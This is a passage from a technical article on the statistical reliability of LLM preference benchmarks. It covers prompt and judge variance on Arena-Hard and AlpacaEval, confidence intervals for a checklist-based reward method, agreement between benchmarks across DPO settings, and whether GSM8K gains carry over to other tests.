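Prompts on similar subjects also carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, four were too close to separate reliably, and six were too close after adjusting for questions on the same subject. Arena-Hard has two prompts from each of its 250 topics, so its 500 prompts may carry somewhat less information than 500 unrelated ones.

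### More answers to the same prompts

A model can answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next. Wang separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions, and finds that the noise in the answers is usually larger when two models answer the same questions.

One of Wang's examples, which resembles a test of a small recipe change, compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software problems. The standard error from randomness in the answers was about six times that from the choice of problems. With one answer per problem, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five successive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

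If chat prompts behaved like programming tasks, collecting ten answers per prompt would cut the number of prompts needed to detect a 1-point gain from about 19,000 to 2,300. The judge would score slightly more answers in total, but researchers wouldn't have to collect thousands of new prompts. Programming agents may vary more between attempts than chat models do, so before relying on this saving, researchers would need to measure how much chat results vary between prompts and between answers to the same prompt.

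### Few prompts or a wavering judge?

A benchmark may fail to separate two models because it has too few prompts or because the judge's verdicts vary between runs. Ayyagari tested both explanations using the ten stored runs of each judge. Ayyagari drew a new sample of prompts 20,000 times, picked one judge run for each prompt, and counted how often the higher-ranked model in each neighbouring pair stayed ahead. A pair was unresolved if this happened in fewer than 95% of the samples.

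Ayyagari then repeated the test twice. The first repeat used new samples of prompts and held the judge's scores fixed at their average over the ten runs. The second kept the prompts fixed and varied only the judge's runs. The table gives how many of the nine pairs were unresolved.

| Benchmark and judge | Only prompts vary | Only judge runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
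| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

For Gemini, the main judge, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were unresolved, and just as many would have been if its verdicts had been fully consistent between runs. Across all the judges, inconsistency added at most one unresolved pair to those already caused by having too few prompts. Rerunning the judge therefore does little to help when a gain is too small for the benchmark to detect.

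The test used one stored answer per model and prompt, so some of the apparent effect of the prompts may be luck in those particular answers. Wang's results suggest that luck could account for a large part of it, in which case more answers per prompt would resolve some of the pairs.

The counts also depend on which ten models are compared, since more similar models would leave more pairs unresolved. Ayyagari concludes that Arena-Hard gaps below 3 points and MT-Bench gaps below 0.2 do not support a claim that one model is better, and says these limits are specific to the experiment. The standard error formula gives a similar Arena-Hard limit. With 500 prompts and $\sigma_D=0.49$, a gap has to reach about 3.6 points to pass the same 95% test.

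### One method's own intervals

Few papers that propose a method publish an interval for the gain itself. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did so for a checklist-based reward in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*. They used GPT-4o to turn each preference pair into a short list of things a good answer should consider, then rewarded the model during reinforcement learning when its written reasoning covered them. The baseline used the same reinforcement learning without the checklist reward.

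GPT-4.1 compared the two models' answers to 480 prompts from three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Half of this difference is the gain in win rate over 50%, which is shown in the last column of the table.

| Model | 95% interval, wins minus losses | Equivalent gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.21 to 16.04 | 0.1 to 8.0 points |
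| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.88 to 17.54 | 0.9 to 8.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.62 to 16.67 | 0.3 to 8.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −0.63 to 15.00 | −0.3 to 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | −1.46 to 14.61 | −0.7 to 7.3 |

The result for Qwen2.5-3B is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a very large one. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 point of win rate would take about 7,500 prompts.

All five intervals overlap almost completely, so the fact that three exclude zero and two don't is no evidence that the method works on only some of the models. The five results are more convincing together. If they were independent, the interval for the average gain in win rate would be about 2.3 to 5.8 points, but they share the same prompts, so the correct interval is probably wider.

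The method's gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where its length-controlled win rate was between 0.02 and 1.97 points above the baseline's, depending on the model. Much of this difference could arise because the same improvement adds fewer points when win rates are low, and the models in this experiment won only about 4% to 26% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after length control. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a baseline wins 13% of comparisons with a stronger opponent, a model that beats that baseline 54% of the time would win only about 1.9 points more. Gains in points are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with different comparison models.

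By the same arithmetic, comparing a tweak directly with its baseline is more efficient. In this example, it would take about half as many prompts as comparing both with the stronger model, assuming Wang's rule for the variance holds.

### Do other benchmarks favour the same settings?

Mahadik and colleagues scored every DPO setting in their grid on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers, which cover science, mathematics, commonsense, truthfulness and following instructions. For each pair of benchmarks in a group, they calculated the rank correlation between the settings' scores on the two benchmarks. The table gives the average correlations for both training datasets.

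| Qwen3 size | Chat, Dolci | Fixed-answer, Dolci | Chat, UltraFeedback | Fixed-answer, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On Dolci, the chat benchmarks agree moderately or well, but the fixed-answer tests barely agree. This contrast is weaker on UltraFeedback and nearly disappears for the 8-billion-parameter model.

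Some settings seem to improve one ability while harming another. The individual correlations range from strongly positive to strongly negative, with an average near zero. Fixed-answer scores that were mostly noise could also produce that average, but the correlations vary more than chance would explain. Their standard deviation on Dolci is 0.37 to 0.64, compared with about 0.24 to 0.33 expected from chance alone with 10 to 18 settings.

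These conflicts affect which model a researcher would choose. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the learning rate with the best average on the fixed-answer tests was ten times the one with the best average on the chat benchmarks. The best setting can also depend on which chat benchmarks a team includes. Mahadik and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of four from the four chat benchmarks, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average for each of the nine shared settings. The original winner came first in 52% to 94% of the draws, depending on model size.

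Agreement among the chat benchmarks doesn't prove that the settings improved chat in general. The same judge scored all four, so a bias toward confident or neatly formatted answers could raise a setting's score on every one. The second judge's rankings were mostly similar, but both judges could share that bias. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench also compared answers against the same SFT model. A stricter check would correlate one benchmark's scores under the first judge with another benchmark's scores under the second. Human votes would still be needed to rule out a bias shared by both judges.

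Benchmarks can disagree even when they share a judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rankings from Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the Elo comparison correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.95, while AlpacaEval's ranking correlated with theirs at −0.17 to −0.42. A team that tuned on AlpacaEval would have tended to choose settings that did badly on the other three.

Mahadik and colleagues suspect that AlpacaEval's format caused its disagreement with the other benchmarks, because its judge names a winner in one token without writing out its reasoning. Length is another possible cause, since AlpacaEval's score was the only one of the four that controlled for length. They didn't test either explanation. The disagreement didn't appear in the two smaller Llama models, where AlpacaEval's correlations with the other benchmarks were 0.60 to 0.95.

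### A gain that stayed on its training problems

Li's experiments show more clearly what happens outside the training task, because none of the scores requires a judge. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K problems, then tested it on three kinds of task, including MATH, which contains 5,000 competition problems. The general score averages results on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (a science test) and WinoGrande (a commonsense test). SGRPO is an online reinforcement-learning method.

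| Training | GSM8K | MATH | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% | – | 59.30% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 27.04% | 59.08% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.50% | 59.24% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.64% | 59.44% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.72% | 59.01% |
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.58% | 59.48% |
| Best minus worst | 19.3 points | 0.54 points | 0.47 points |

Outside GSM8K, the methods scored almost the same. MATH's lower scores don't explain this, because the same difference in odds as on GSM8K would have put the best and worst methods about 15 points apart on MATH. The pattern was similar at 7 billion parameters, where the gap between the best and worst methods was 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.71 on the general tests. SimPO scored highest on GSM8K at that size and lowest on the general tests.

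The order of the five methods on MATH means very little, because each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Li describes the results as a reversal of the ranking, with SimPO rising from last to second and SGRPO falling from first to fourth. But five equally good models would typically differ by about 1 point from best to worst, if their scores had the usual correlation of 0.5. The spread here is smaller, which suggests that the five models gave much the same answers.

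Li thinks the choice of method matters most on tasks where the format of the answer affects the score. Format was important at 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't explain the spread at 1.5 billion, where SFT led SimPO in the original runs by 11.2 points under strict marking and 12.5 under lenient marking. That spread is more likely because the models learned something specific to GSM8K's style of problem.

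Much of the 19.3-point spread comes from changes larger than a tweak, such as using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. SimPO's poor score accounts for much of the rest, and its settings may have been unsuitable. The experiment used a narrow training set, so a tweak tested on UltraFeedback's varied prompts could carry over better. Still, if differences this large can disappear on another mathematics test, a 2-point gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a general improvement.

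### When a gain doesn't appear elsewhere

If a gain doesn't appear on a second benchmark, the original gain may have been false, it may have been real but limited to one skill, or the second benchmark may not be sensitive enough to show it. As with gains on two models, the results conflict only if the interval for the difference between the two gains excludes zero.

Testing the same two models on new prompts that are similar to AlpacaEval's, but weren't used to choose the tweak's settings, would help show whether the original gain was real. If the gain disappears on a test large enough to detect it, the original result probably came from luck or from tuning on the benchmark. If the gain remains, the next step is to find out what the second benchmark can detect. Comparing the SFT model with plain DPO is useful here because the difference between them is usually large. If even those two models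 score the same on the second benchmark, its results are weak evidence about a tweak.

In Li's results, the GSM8K differences are too large to be due to luck in the choice of problems, and MATH has enough problems to reliably detect a gap of about 1.8 points. The best explanation is therefore that the gain is limited to one skill. Li gives no MATH score for the starting model, so it is hard to tell whether this kind of training affects MATH scores at all.

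An unchanged score on a fixed-answer test can also be a good result. A tweak meant to improve conversation would not obviously raise a science score, and the science test is mainly there to detect damage, as in the online DPO runs where the win rate rose while general accuracy fell. The test must be large enough to rule out a loss that would matter. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a 2-point loss could easily go unnoticed.

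Enough new prompts are fairly easy to find. Arena-Hard started with 200,000 real user queries, about ten times the number needed to detect a 1-point gain. At the price Lushtaku and colleagues report for Gemma 4 31B, judging a tweak and its baseline on 19,000 prompts would cost about $10, or $19 using both answer orders.
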